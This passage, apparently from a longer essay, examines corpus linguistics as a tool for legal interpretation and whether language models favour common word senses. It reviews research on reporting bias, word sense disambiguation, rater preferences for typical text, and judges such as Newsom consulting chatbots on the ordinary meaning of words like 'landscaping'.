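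### Whose language does the corpus contain?

Zoldan (2019), in *Corpus Linguistics and the Dream of Objectivity*, argues that a judge's choice of corpus is subjective and can affect the result, because nothing about a word or a corpus determines which corpus to search. The News on the Web corpus, for example, includes publications from India, Nigeria and Kenya unless the researcher excludes them, as Lee and Mouritsen mostly did. The Corpus of Historical American English includes film scripts and poetry.

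Some lawyers reply that they use a general corpus for ordinary words and would use a legal one for technical terms. Zoldan answers that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of word apart, and that people don't follow the distinction in practice. In the 2011 adoption case, Lee decided that "custody" should have its legal meaning, but then searched a general corpus that contained no statutes.

A raw count also doesn't show how many writers the examples came from. Slocum and Gries point out that some words are spread evenly through a corpus while others are concentrated in a handful of texts, a difference linguists measure as dispersion. A hundred examples of "vehicle" from one newspaper series about spacecraft are much weaker evidence of how people use the word than a hundred examples from a hundred authors. Lee and Mouritsen's counts don't distinguish between the two.

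Zoldan argues more broadly that statutes differ from the texts in a general corpus in their purpose, audience and wording. The wording is the easiest difference to see. A federal law makes it a crime to fraudulently "utter" a defaced coin, which here means to pass it as money, although in everyday English people utter words. Lawyers also repeat names differently. In a contract that says "Buyer promises that Buyer will pay", both mentions refer to the same person, but readers of "John kissed John's girlfriend" will normally assume there are two Johns.

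Zoldan supports the claim that purpose affects interpretation with a 2001 experiment by Paul van den Broek and colleagues, who gave people the same texts and told some to read for study and others for entertainment. Those reading for study looked for connections within the text and tried to make it coherent, while the others connected it more to their own experiences. The experiment shows that purpose affects the inferences people draw from a text, but not that it changes the sense in which they understand a word like "carry", which Zoldan would need to show for most of the disputed cases.

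Zoldan's point about audience is stronger. Many statutes are instructions to government agencies, and even a simple criminal law has police officers, lawyers and judges among its readers. He concludes that looking for statutory meaning in a general corpus is never appropriate.

That goes too far. Lee and Mouritsen reply that experts are always part of the audience but often not all of it, since much criminal law also addresses ordinary people, who are entitled to fair warning. Zoldan's evidence that ordinary people can't understand statutes is a serious problem for the idea of fair warning, but it is hardly a reason to stop asking what the words would convey to them.

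Lee and Mouritsen also complain that Zoldan names no case in which the difference in audience would distort a search result. Their own work on *Mont* provides one, because general English and the US Code gave opposite results for "imprisoned". The general corpus would have misled a judge who wanted to know how Congress uses the word.

The right speech community may also be narrower than either the public or the legal profession. Lee and Mouritsen discuss an earlier article in which Bernstein suggested that the relevant readers of the law in *Taniguchi* might be the judges who decide which side pays the costs, rather than professional interpreters. For drug sentencing laws like the one in *Muscarello*, she suggested that the relevant community might be African Americans, because police disproportionately arrest them for drug offenses. Each choice may be defensible, but it rests on a view about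 whom the law should address, which a corpus can't supply.

### How far narrowing a search can go

Lee and Mouritsen reply that these criticisms are arguments for better searches. A researcher can require the same grammar as the statute, choose texts from the right decade and genre, and build a corpus from the language of any speech community. A judge who wants to carry out the legislators' intentions can study legislative language, and one who cares about fair notice can study everyday English. They add that everybody agrees context is important, but that courts have no shared idea of what it includes or how to examine it, and that the critics have not offered a better method.

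Frequency is a better guide to meaning when the corpus contains only texts from similar situations. In a corpus of conversations in piano workshops, "keys" would refer to piano keys about 95 percent of the time, and an assistant who relied on that figure would interpret the word correctly. Counts still reflect what people had occasion to talk about, but this matters less the closer the texts are to the situation.

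But every restriction leaves fewer examples. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 uses of a word, and a judge restricts the search by grammar, period, genre and speech community. If each restriction keeps one use in ten, only ten remain. Even if all ten have the same sense, another sense could plausibly account for as much as 26 percent of such uses. Lee and Mouritsen had this problem with the historical corpus, where they found only 20 lines about carrying guns that they could classify. The loss isn't always so severe. The US Code contains thousands of uses of "imprisoned", but Congress often writes about prison, and most disputed words are probably much rarer in statutes.

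Slocum and Gries doubt that anyone could easily build a corpus that reproduces the specific context of a statute, partly because legal situations often have no counterpart outside the law. A corpus of legal texts would help with some words, but Zoldan points out that legal English is not uniform, so one technical term can have several meanings.

A concordance line seldom records what the writer wanted to achieve, and a larger corpus would not solve that problem. We could collect every park rule in the United States that contains the words "no vehicles" and still not know whether a particular council would want to keep out Fuller's truck on its pedestal. That depends on whether the council was worried about noise, accidents or something else.

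Records of the debate over a law may contain this information. Lee and Mouritsen report that Brigham Young University's law school was building a corpus of such records. A statement of purpose is useful because it is about the law in question, so finding many similar statements in a corpus doesn't make it more useful. In *Muscarello*, Breyer quoted the law's chief sponsor, who said in 1968 that its aim was to persuade a man tempted to commit a felony "to leave his gun at home". Given that aim, Breyer thought it would make no sense to punish someone who walks to a drug sale with a gun in a bag but not someone who drives there with the same bag in the car.

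The sponsor's remark is limited evidence because a sponsor speaks for one member of Congress, and the members may not have shared an intention. Zoldan cites interviews in which congressional staff told Victoria Nourse and Jane Schachter that legislators who disagree sometimes choose ambiguous words deliberately, each side hoping that a court or agency will later decide in its favor. A driver also can't be expected to have read the debates, so the remark is much better evidence of intended meaning than of what the law conveyed to the public.

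Lee and Mouritsen object that such records are also texts that someone has to interpret. That is true, but we can tell without a corpus that a man with a gun in his glove compartment hasn't left it at home.

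## Do language models favour the common reading?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. That text includes the same sorts of newspapers, books and websites that lawyers search when they count words. A model might therefore have the same faults as a word count, and interpret "keys" in a piano workshop as door keys because people write about door keys more often.

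But a language model does not work by counting how often a word has each sense. It estimates

$$P(\text{next piece of text} \mid \text{all the text before it})$$

and the earlier text can change the estimate completely. Lee and Mouritsen's figure of 95 percent for guns carried on the person stays the same whatever else a sentence contains. Suppose a story begins "He locked the pistol in the glove compartment and drove off", then mentions that he was still carrying it when the police stopped him. A program that has to predict the next sentence will do much better if it expects the officers to open the glove compartment than if it expects them to find a holster.

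Training rewards the use of such clues. In pretraining, the first stage, the program gives a probability to every possible next piece of text and receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. In the piano workshop, "keys" refers to piano keys 95 percent of the time. If the program had to predict which kind of keys came next, its average penalty would be 1.54 using the general corpus share of 20 percent, and 0.20 using the correct 95 percent. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce this penalty, so the program moves away from the overall share wherever the context is informative.

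Narrowing a corpus search can leave a judge with too few examples. A language model has less trouble with this because it doesn't need earlier text that matches the situation exactly. What it has learned from stories about guns in trunks and saddlebags also affects its predictions about glove compartments. A modern language model also computes a new list of numbers for each occurrence of a word, so "keys" gets different numbers in a sentence about pianos and in one about locksmiths. The embeddings that Gries and colleagues used give each word one fixed list.

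Frequency still matters when the context doesn't help. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must". "May" can express permission, as in "you may leave", or possibility, as in "it may rain". Extra conversation around the sentence helped the larger models a great deal, but larger models trained on general text also leaned towards the more common sense. That is a sensible default when the context leaves the meaning unclear, but it does harm when the context points to the less common sense.

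### Murders, plane crashes and bananas

A program can predict text well and still be wrong about what usually happens, because people seldom write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured this in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

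Their figures for crashes show how large the distortion can be. The last column divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The comparison is rough because the web text also discusses other years and countries, but an aeroplane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The legal objection about hurricanes and burst pipes is based on the same kind of distortion.

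Gordon and Van Durme explain it partly by what interests people and partly by Grice's account of conversation, since we mention a pencil's colour if it is blue but not if it is yellow, as people would expect. Programs that build general knowledge from such a record can draw strange conclusions. One program, Cyc, inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had information about from that period were.

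Some sentences reveal what their writers take for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A count of broken and unbroken glasses would record only an unbroken one. A program that learns when to expect the word "but" could learn that implication from the sentence, so prediction might recover common knowledge that counting misses.

The first tests of this gave mixed results. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that for things that are common but rarely mentioned, models' estimates of frequency were more accurate than the frequencies in their training text. But the models also overestimated how often very rare things happen, which made that part of the bias worse. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) examined the colours of objects and concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models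 trained only on text.

"Green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books, and a small model called RoBERTa ranked green first when asked what colour most bananas are. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* For 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often appears before the object's name was right 44 percent of the time, and RoBERTa was right 43 percent of the time. Google's PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt, scored 53 percent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 73 percent with 62 billion and 81 percent with 540 billion.

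The largest models' answers also matched human judgments more closely than they matched the counts. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from better memory for phrases like "green banana", although Liu and colleagues note that the models could have memorised longer passages that give the usual colour. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM scored only 53 percent. It had evidently learned the colours, but needed the examples to show that the question was about real bananas, not about what people write next to the word "banana".

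By 2026 researchers could treat reporting bias as a past problem for text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues write in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) that collections of common-sense facts overcame it, though the colour results suggest that larger models also helped. They found that the bias persists in models that learn from pictures and captions. Someone who posts a photograph may write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to mention the 37 people standing behind a field. In one collection of web images, only about 0.1 percent of captions describe where one thing is in relation to another.

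Kamath and colleagues tested models on spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. Openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. More data and larger models didn't close the gap, but captions from writers told to include the missing details helped. This probably differs from the banana case because text contains plenty of indirect evidence about the colour of bananas, whereas a caption that never mentions position gives a model nothing to learn from.

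Reporting bias matters for instructions because people leave the obvious out of those too. Lieber's housekeeper didn't tell the servant to bring back the change. A follower who has learned only what people write down could miss such unstated expectations, but the results for text suggest that large models have learned a good deal more than that.

### Rare senses of ordinary words

Word sense disambiguation is the most direct test of whether models favour a word's common meaning. The model is given a passage with one word marked and has to pick the sense that fits from those listed in a database called WordNet. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 examples. One passage describes an old stone church among fields, and the model has to choose from 17 senses of "field", including a battlefield and an open plain.

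Always choosing the most frequent sense is right 61.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9 percent. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.7 percent.

These totals are enough to calculate each model's minimum accuracy on rarer senses. The most frequent sense is wrong for 38.4 percent of the examples, and GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 4.4 percent. Even if all its mistakes were on examples with a rarer sense, it got 89 percent of those examples right (34.0 out of 38.4). A model that always chose the most frequent sense would have got none of them right. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 55 percent, so it could still have a strong bias towards the most frequent sense.

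The answer key might overstate the models' accuracy. Philippov and colleagues used versions of GPT-5.5 to pick out 363 doubtful labels in an earlier key, and three lexicographers then reviewed those labels and changed 211. They did not review the labels that GPT-5.5 accepted. But the best model still scored 92.1 percent on the earlier key, so it must have scored at least about 80 percent on the rarer senses. On the 211 changed examples, the models' answers matched the new labels far more often than the old ones, so the models can't have been reproducing an answer key from their training text.

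The senses were listed in order of frequency, which could have given the models a hint, but Philippov and colleagues tested shuffled lists and report that the ordering doesn't explain the result. The task is still easier than ordinary reading, where a reader has to think of the possible senses without a list.

Many of the remaining mistakes involve very fine distinctions. WordNet, for example, has separate senses of "however" for conceding a point and for drawing a contrast. All three lexicographers agreed on only 124 of the 363 doubtful cases. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the best models reached 98.7 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for always choosing the most frequent sense.

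The results differ for small models. In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) trained models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer to choose word senses in general English. The training improved the models' scores on ordinary tests but lowered them on two sets of difficult examples, one made up of rare and specialised senses. The models had apparently learned to rely more on common senses. The paper gives the example of a report that "the final shot was delayed" by an ignition problem, where "shot" means a rocket launch but a careless reader might think of a gun.

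Their remedy is to have other programs search the web for an equal number of examples of every plausible sense, two per sense in English, before the model chooses. They report the best results so far on both difficult sets. This is a good way to make a model consider a rare sense when the context points to it, but it would work badly for the note on the bus, because giving both senses equal weight discards the only information the reader has about which is more likely.

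### When the right answer is unlikely text

A model can interpret an instruction correctly and still favour familiar wording when carrying it out. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this from the fact that models learn by predicting text piece by piece, which is called autoregression. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer, so probability should make no difference.

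In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It got 51 percent right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97 percent right if the answer was a natural sentence and 53 percent if it was not.

GPT-4 also made mistakes on unusual versions of tasks it could otherwise do. Messages decoded by shifting each letter 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than those with a shift of 12. When the shift was 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that was "not exactly planned from the beginning". When it was 12, GPT-4 decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave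 a wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

Bayes' rule helps explain the mistakes. Suppose a model's attempt at decoding makes the right sentence 20 times as plausible as a more natural-sounding one, but the natural-sounding one is 100 times as likely as a piece of English. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. If the decoding were reliable enough to favour the right sentence by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 in its favour. The preference for likely text is the same in both cases, but it causes a mistake only when the decoding is unreliable. We should therefore expect the mistakes to become rarer as models improve, and to last longest on the hardest examples.

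In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason through a problem before answering. On the cipher, o1 scored 92 percent for the most likely messages and 47 percent for the least likely, so the gap remained, though the scores were much higher than those of earlier models. The difference between common and unusual versions of a task almost disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent.

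The difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also produced far more hidden reasoning for the unusual versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, even when it got both versions right. GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can decode. More recent tests of the same weakness mostly use puzzles.

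### Familiar riddles with a word changed

The answer to the well-known riddle "What has keys but can't open a lock?" is a piano. If someone asks instead what has keys and *can* open a lock, the answer might be a caretaker. The changed word makes "piano" wrong, but nearly everything else in the question resembles text that usually leads to that answer.

Several groups have tested models on altered puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed the conditions in elementary school problems. Showing the models worked examples or warning them about possible changes helped, but they still scored more than 30 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 famous logic puzzles to make their answers obvious. Every model did much better on the hard originals than on the easy versions, and some of the wrong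 answers repeated the solution to the original almost exactly.

People don't seem to have the same difficulty. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and gave them to eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

The most recent of these tests shows some improvement. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with questions that look like riddles but need a literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the riddles and 50.7 percent on the lookalikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning for the large majority of the lookalikes. Each of the other eight kept looking for an inventive answer more than a third of the time.

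Part of the gap comes from memory. When given the first 40 percent of each riddle, the models could complete up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that remembered more riddles also answered more of them correctly. The 84.9 percent score therefore probably overstates how well they work out riddles. But memory alone can't explain why the models looked for inventive answers to plain questions.

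When someone types a famous riddle with one word wrong, it is reasonable for a model to give the famous answer if the change makes the question senseless, because the person may have misquoted the riddle. That answer is hard to defend when the altered question makes perfect sense and has an obvious answer. The same habit would be dangerous in following instructions, where the unusual detail is often the reason for writing the instruction at all.

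This effect seems to have shrunk least. The largest models rarely miss the right sense of a word, and they correctly give yellow as the colour of bananas, but in mid-2026 most of the models tested still answered a plain question as if it were a riddle when it looked like one. Gemini's result suggests that learning by prediction doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

### What human raters add

After pretraining a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this post-training can strengthen the influence of frequency, because people like text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this preference typicality bias.

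They tested it on a public collection of model responses that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the raters found the more predictable response more helpful. To measure predictability, they used the probability that a model with only pretraining gave to each response. They assumed that

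$$\text{rating} = \text{true quality} + \alpha \times \ln P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + \text{noise}$$

so that a positive $\alpha$ means a preference for predictable text. It came out at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. This is strong evidence that raters reward predictable responses, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be the more predictable.

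A common method of post-training adjusts the model to earn high ratings while keeping it close to its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues show that the ideal result of this method is

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})^{\gamma} \times e^{\text{true quality}/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its pretrained version. If two responses are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and $\gamma$ is 2. The odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the first response now has a probability of 94 percent.

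The probabilities in the formula depend on the prompt, so the raters' preference for familiar text pushes a model in post-training towards the sense it already gives the highest probability in context, which may not be the word's most common sense. If a pretrained model picks up the clue that the instruction comes from a piano workshop, it might give the piano keys 95 percent, and with $\gamma$ at 2 this rises to 99.7 percent. If it mostly misses the clue and gives them only 40 percent, they fall to 31 percent. The preference therefore reinforces a good reading of the context and makes a bad one worse, unless the raters notice the mistake and mark it down heavily enough.

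The evidence that post-training reduces variety is strong, but raters can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues studied Tulu 3, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, and measured how much its poems differed from one another. The pretrained model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers, then to 10.8 percent after training on preferences between answers. Most of the drop in percentage points came before the preference training.

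*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. It agrees with Zhang and colleagues that the bias towards conventional answers would remain even if developers measured raters' preferences perfectly.

Using models as raters may not solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favours predictable writing as a judge.

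The loss of variety can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose at random among equally likely options, and they gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. In some cases the model's internal scores favoured that option by more than a million to one. The models could still correctly describe the even distribution they were supposed to follow.

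This is mostly harmless for someone who wants a single interpretation. A reader who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the note on the bus means door keys should choose door keys every time, not four times out of five. It becomes misleading if someone asks a model the same question a hundred times and takes the near-unanimous answers as a sign that people would agree.

Models can still give less common answers when prompted differently. When asked to name a US state, they kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as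 asking for one at a time.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model to list all the answers it could. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of those answers in up to 100 attempts when asked only for a list, and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities.

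## Can a language model tell a judge what words ordinarily mean?

In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a language model what "landscaping" ordinarily means. The case was *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A family had hired James Snell for yard work that included setting a trampoline into the ground. He dug a pit, built a concrete-block wall inside it and put a wooden cap around the edge. A friend's daughter later hurt her face, allegedly by hitting the wood. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", but the insurer refused to pay because it didn't think installing a trampoline counted.

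*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes how Newsom consulted dictionaries and then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples such as planting trees and installing paths and fences. Newsom thought this was sensible, so he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's chatbot gave a similar definition but a more equivocal answer about the trampoline. Newsom had first thought the idea of consulting a chatbot "positively ludicrous" but ended up at "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

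The answers didn't decide the case. The majority relied on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the contract. Snell had ticked "no" to a question about whether he built or put up playground equipment.

Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier while demanding the money in the register, and the robbery took about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines increase the punishment if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Asked what the phrase meant, ChatGPT defined it as limiting or preventing movement with "physical force or some kind of device". Claude gave two slightly different replies to the same question, which worried Newsom, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. Nearly all the replies described restraint as involving human touch or a tangible object.

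According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, regular dictionaries don't define the phrase, which is part of why Newsom turned to chatbots. He thought that pointing a gun at someone without touching or trapping them was not physical restraint, but earlier decisions bound the court, so he joined the ruling against Deleon.

Thirty replies are weaker evidence than they seem. Newsom asked the same question every time, so he could see how much the replies varied by chance but not whether a different wording would have changed them. Post-training also makes a model's answers vary much less than people's do, so thirty replies from three models are not equivalent to the opinions of thirty speakers.

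The definition also doesn't settle the dispute. A gun is "some kind of device", and it presumably kept the cashier from leaving. The typical examples, such as handcuffs and straps, don't help much either, because concluding that a gunman doesn't restrain anyone just because he isn't among the examples would be a version of the nonappearance fallacy.

Newsom wrote in *Snell* that chatbots are best used to help discern how people use and understand language, as a dictionary does, and not to apply a meaning to the facts of a case. By that standard, his question about the trampoline was a mistake, though it was more useful to Snell than his other question.

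### The case for asking

Newsom mainly argued that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous amount of text, which he thought ranged from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads". He added that they can take account of context, for example to distinguish the bat in an attic from the one in a baseball player's hands. Anyone can use them, and he thought they had advantages over surveys and corpus searches. He also listed drawbacks: they make things up, they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and people may try to manipulate them.

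In the introduction to his *Snell* opinion, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, he predicted that many readers would "reflexively condemn" the proposal "as heresy". Miller (2025) reports in *Extraordinary Meaning* that the responses have in fact ranged from enthusiasm to decided scepticism.

Two law professors, Arbel and Hoffman, had already made a broader case for contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). The title is their term for using language models to interpret legal texts. One of their examples is a fertilizer firm's burglary insurance. The policy required visible marks made by tools, in order to exclude inside jobs. The insurer refused to pay after a break-in because the only marks were from tyres. Insurance law usually protects what a customer could reasonably expect, but false consensus bias makes a judge's own guess about that unreliable. A survey would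 help, but few contract disputes are worth the cost.

Their standard therefore allows a model to make mistakes, as long as it does better than what courts would otherwise use at that price. This seems right for a small dispute. It is less convincing in a criminal case like *Deleon*, where the state can afford a survey and the defendant may spend longer in prison.

### Other judges and a dog named Cinnamon

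The next well-known American example, the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025), had little to do with word meanings. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of cruelty to animals for leaving her dog in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes when it was 98 degrees Fahrenheit outside. The appeal depended partly on whether common knowledge was enough to prove that the dog faced a strong likelihood of harm.

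Judge Deahl, who would have upheld the conviction, asked ChatGPT whether it could say so beyond a reasonable doubt. It said yes and elaborated at length, according to *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about the facts of an earlier case, which concerned whether a car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that proof beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors.

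The majority reversed the conviction and warned that judging by "common sense" instead of evidence increases the risk of factual error. For example, a thick coat helps keep some dogs cool, although it sounds like a danger in the heat. ChatGPT's answer seems open to the same objection because of reporting bias. People write about dogs that die in hot cars and post warnings, but hardly anyone writes about a dog that "looked fine", as the officer who examined Cinnamon thought she did.

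Judge Howard agreed with the majority and wrote separately about AI. He thought both sides had used ChatGPT to think harder about the case rather than hand the decision to it. He was more worried about confidentiality, because a judge who uploads the briefs to a chatbot before the court announces who will hear the case could reveal that he or she is on the panel.

Judges have used chatbots to interpret law in Colombia, India and Pakistan too, according to Waldon and colleagues. In a December 2025 survey, 61.6 percent of the American federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but that figure includes all uses, such as research and summaries. Lawyers are still debating the approach in *Snell*. In August 2026, *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in *Colorado Lawyer*, discussed its implications for insurance policies and raised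 serious questions about accuracy, accountability and bias.

### What people say about words and how they use them

Newsom's argument assumes that a chatbot's answer about "landscaping" summarizes how people have used the word. Waldon and colleagues call his approach a "direct query" and think judges should not rely on it. Two of them make the central objection in a later study with Abhishek Purushothama and Junghyun Min, *Prompting from the bench* (2025). They argue that a model asked about a word's meaning probably draws on what people say about language, not on how they use it.

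The training text includes both ordinary uses of a word, such as a customer's complaint that the landscaping cost too much, and discussions of its meaning, such as a dictionary entry, a textbook or a forum argument about whether a patio counts as landscaping. A program that has learned to predict text will answer a question about meaning with the kind of text that usually follows such questions, which is discussion of meaning. The ordinary uses may have taught the model to use "landscaping" correctly in a sentence, but that doesn't mean it can review them and report how people use the word. Purushothama and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on whether models can reflect on language in this way.

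ChatGPT's definition fits this account because it reads like a dictionary entry. It is also so broad that it covers paving a garden to make a car park and putting up a billboard, since both alter the visible features of land for a practical purpose. A broad dictionary definition also misled people in Tobia's experiments. ChatGPT defended its answer about the trampoline by repeating its definition, so Newsom may in effect have consulted another dictionary.

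This is a strong objection to Newsom's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Ordinary meaning is about what readers understand, and a record of use is imperfect evidence of that too. A family with a new trampoline will write that they "had a trampoline put in" whether or not they think "landscaping" covers it. What people say about words is closer to what a survey collects. Purushothama and colleagues accept that a model might be a reliable and cheap tool if it could accurately combine ordinary people's opinions about meaning. But most text about words probably comes from lexicographers, teachers and people who enjoy arguing about words, and surveying only them would be a poor way to learn what ordinary readers understand.

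A chatbot's reply also has no equivalent of concordance lines. Anyone who doubts Lee and Mouritsen's figures for "carry" can read the sentences and recode them. Newsom called his research relatively transparent, and he did publish his prompts and the replies, but nobody can trace a reply to the passages that shaped it. A chatbot that searches the web can link to the pages it found, but not to the text the model learned from. Thomas Lee, a leading advocate of using corpora in American courts, has objected on these grounds. He and the linguist Jesse Egbert describe a model's output as artificial intuition, a pointed criticism because counting words was meant to replace the judge's own intuition.

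Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, divide the problems into two gaps. The reliability gap is about whether a method gives the same result when repeated. They compare a single prompt to a consumer survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The epistemic gap is about whether the method measures the right thing. Asking breakfast-cereal consumers for the temperature of the sun would not measure it, even if the survey were large, careful and perfectly repeatable.

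The cereal comparison is less apt for word meanings than for astronomy, because what a word means depends at least partly on what ordinary speakers think it covers. But a chatbot isn't one of those speakers. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that its text predictions have to match speakers' judgments, and that nobody has shown that they do. They are especially suspicious of answers that gain trust by being well written, as Newsom's first definition did.

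The companies that build chatbots also decide how the chatbots answer, through post-training, hidden instructions and sometimes output filters. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private interests therefore shape the evidence. Dictionary publishers are private companies too, but they aren't usually parties to lawsuits that depend on the meaning of common words, while AI developers increasingly are.

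### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

We can test both gaps by asking a model the same question in several ways and comparing its answers with people's. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier study, in which over 1,300 Americans had judged whether a policy covered a loss. About 30 people judged each scenario. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident breaks a GPS device in the car.

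They put each scenario to 15 models in nine phrasings. The simplest asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", and another offered "no or yes". Some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered, or with a statement that the customer was not. Two more labelled the options A and B, in different orders. A consistent model would reach the same verdict on a scenario in all nine phrasings.

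All nine phrasings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Coin tosses would have produced about eight such matches, since nine tosses all agree one time in 256. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios in the simplest phrasing, behavior that Purushothama and colleagues compare to a stopped clock.

But the total doesn't show how much the models differed. The table sorts the scenarios by how many of the nine phrasings led to the more common verdict.

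| Phrasings that gave the same verdict | All 15 models | GPT-4 | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 31% | 3% | 49% |
| 6 of 9 | 34% | 7% | 33% |
| 7 of 9 | 27% | 41% | 14% |
| 8 of 9 | 7% | 46% | 4% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4% |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven phrasings for 91 percent of the scenarios, compared with 18 percent for coin tosses. Its answers changed most when it was asked whether it disagreed that the customer is not covered. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that many people would have to read that question twice. Even without the four phrasings that caused the most trouble, the verdicts matched in only a third of the cases across all the models.

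GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. It matched the majority on 83 percent of the scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched on 61 percent. The 83 percent is a favorable estimate, because the researchers used the phrasing that worked best for GPT-4 and fitted the cutoff between yes and no to the human answers. They argue that a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose.

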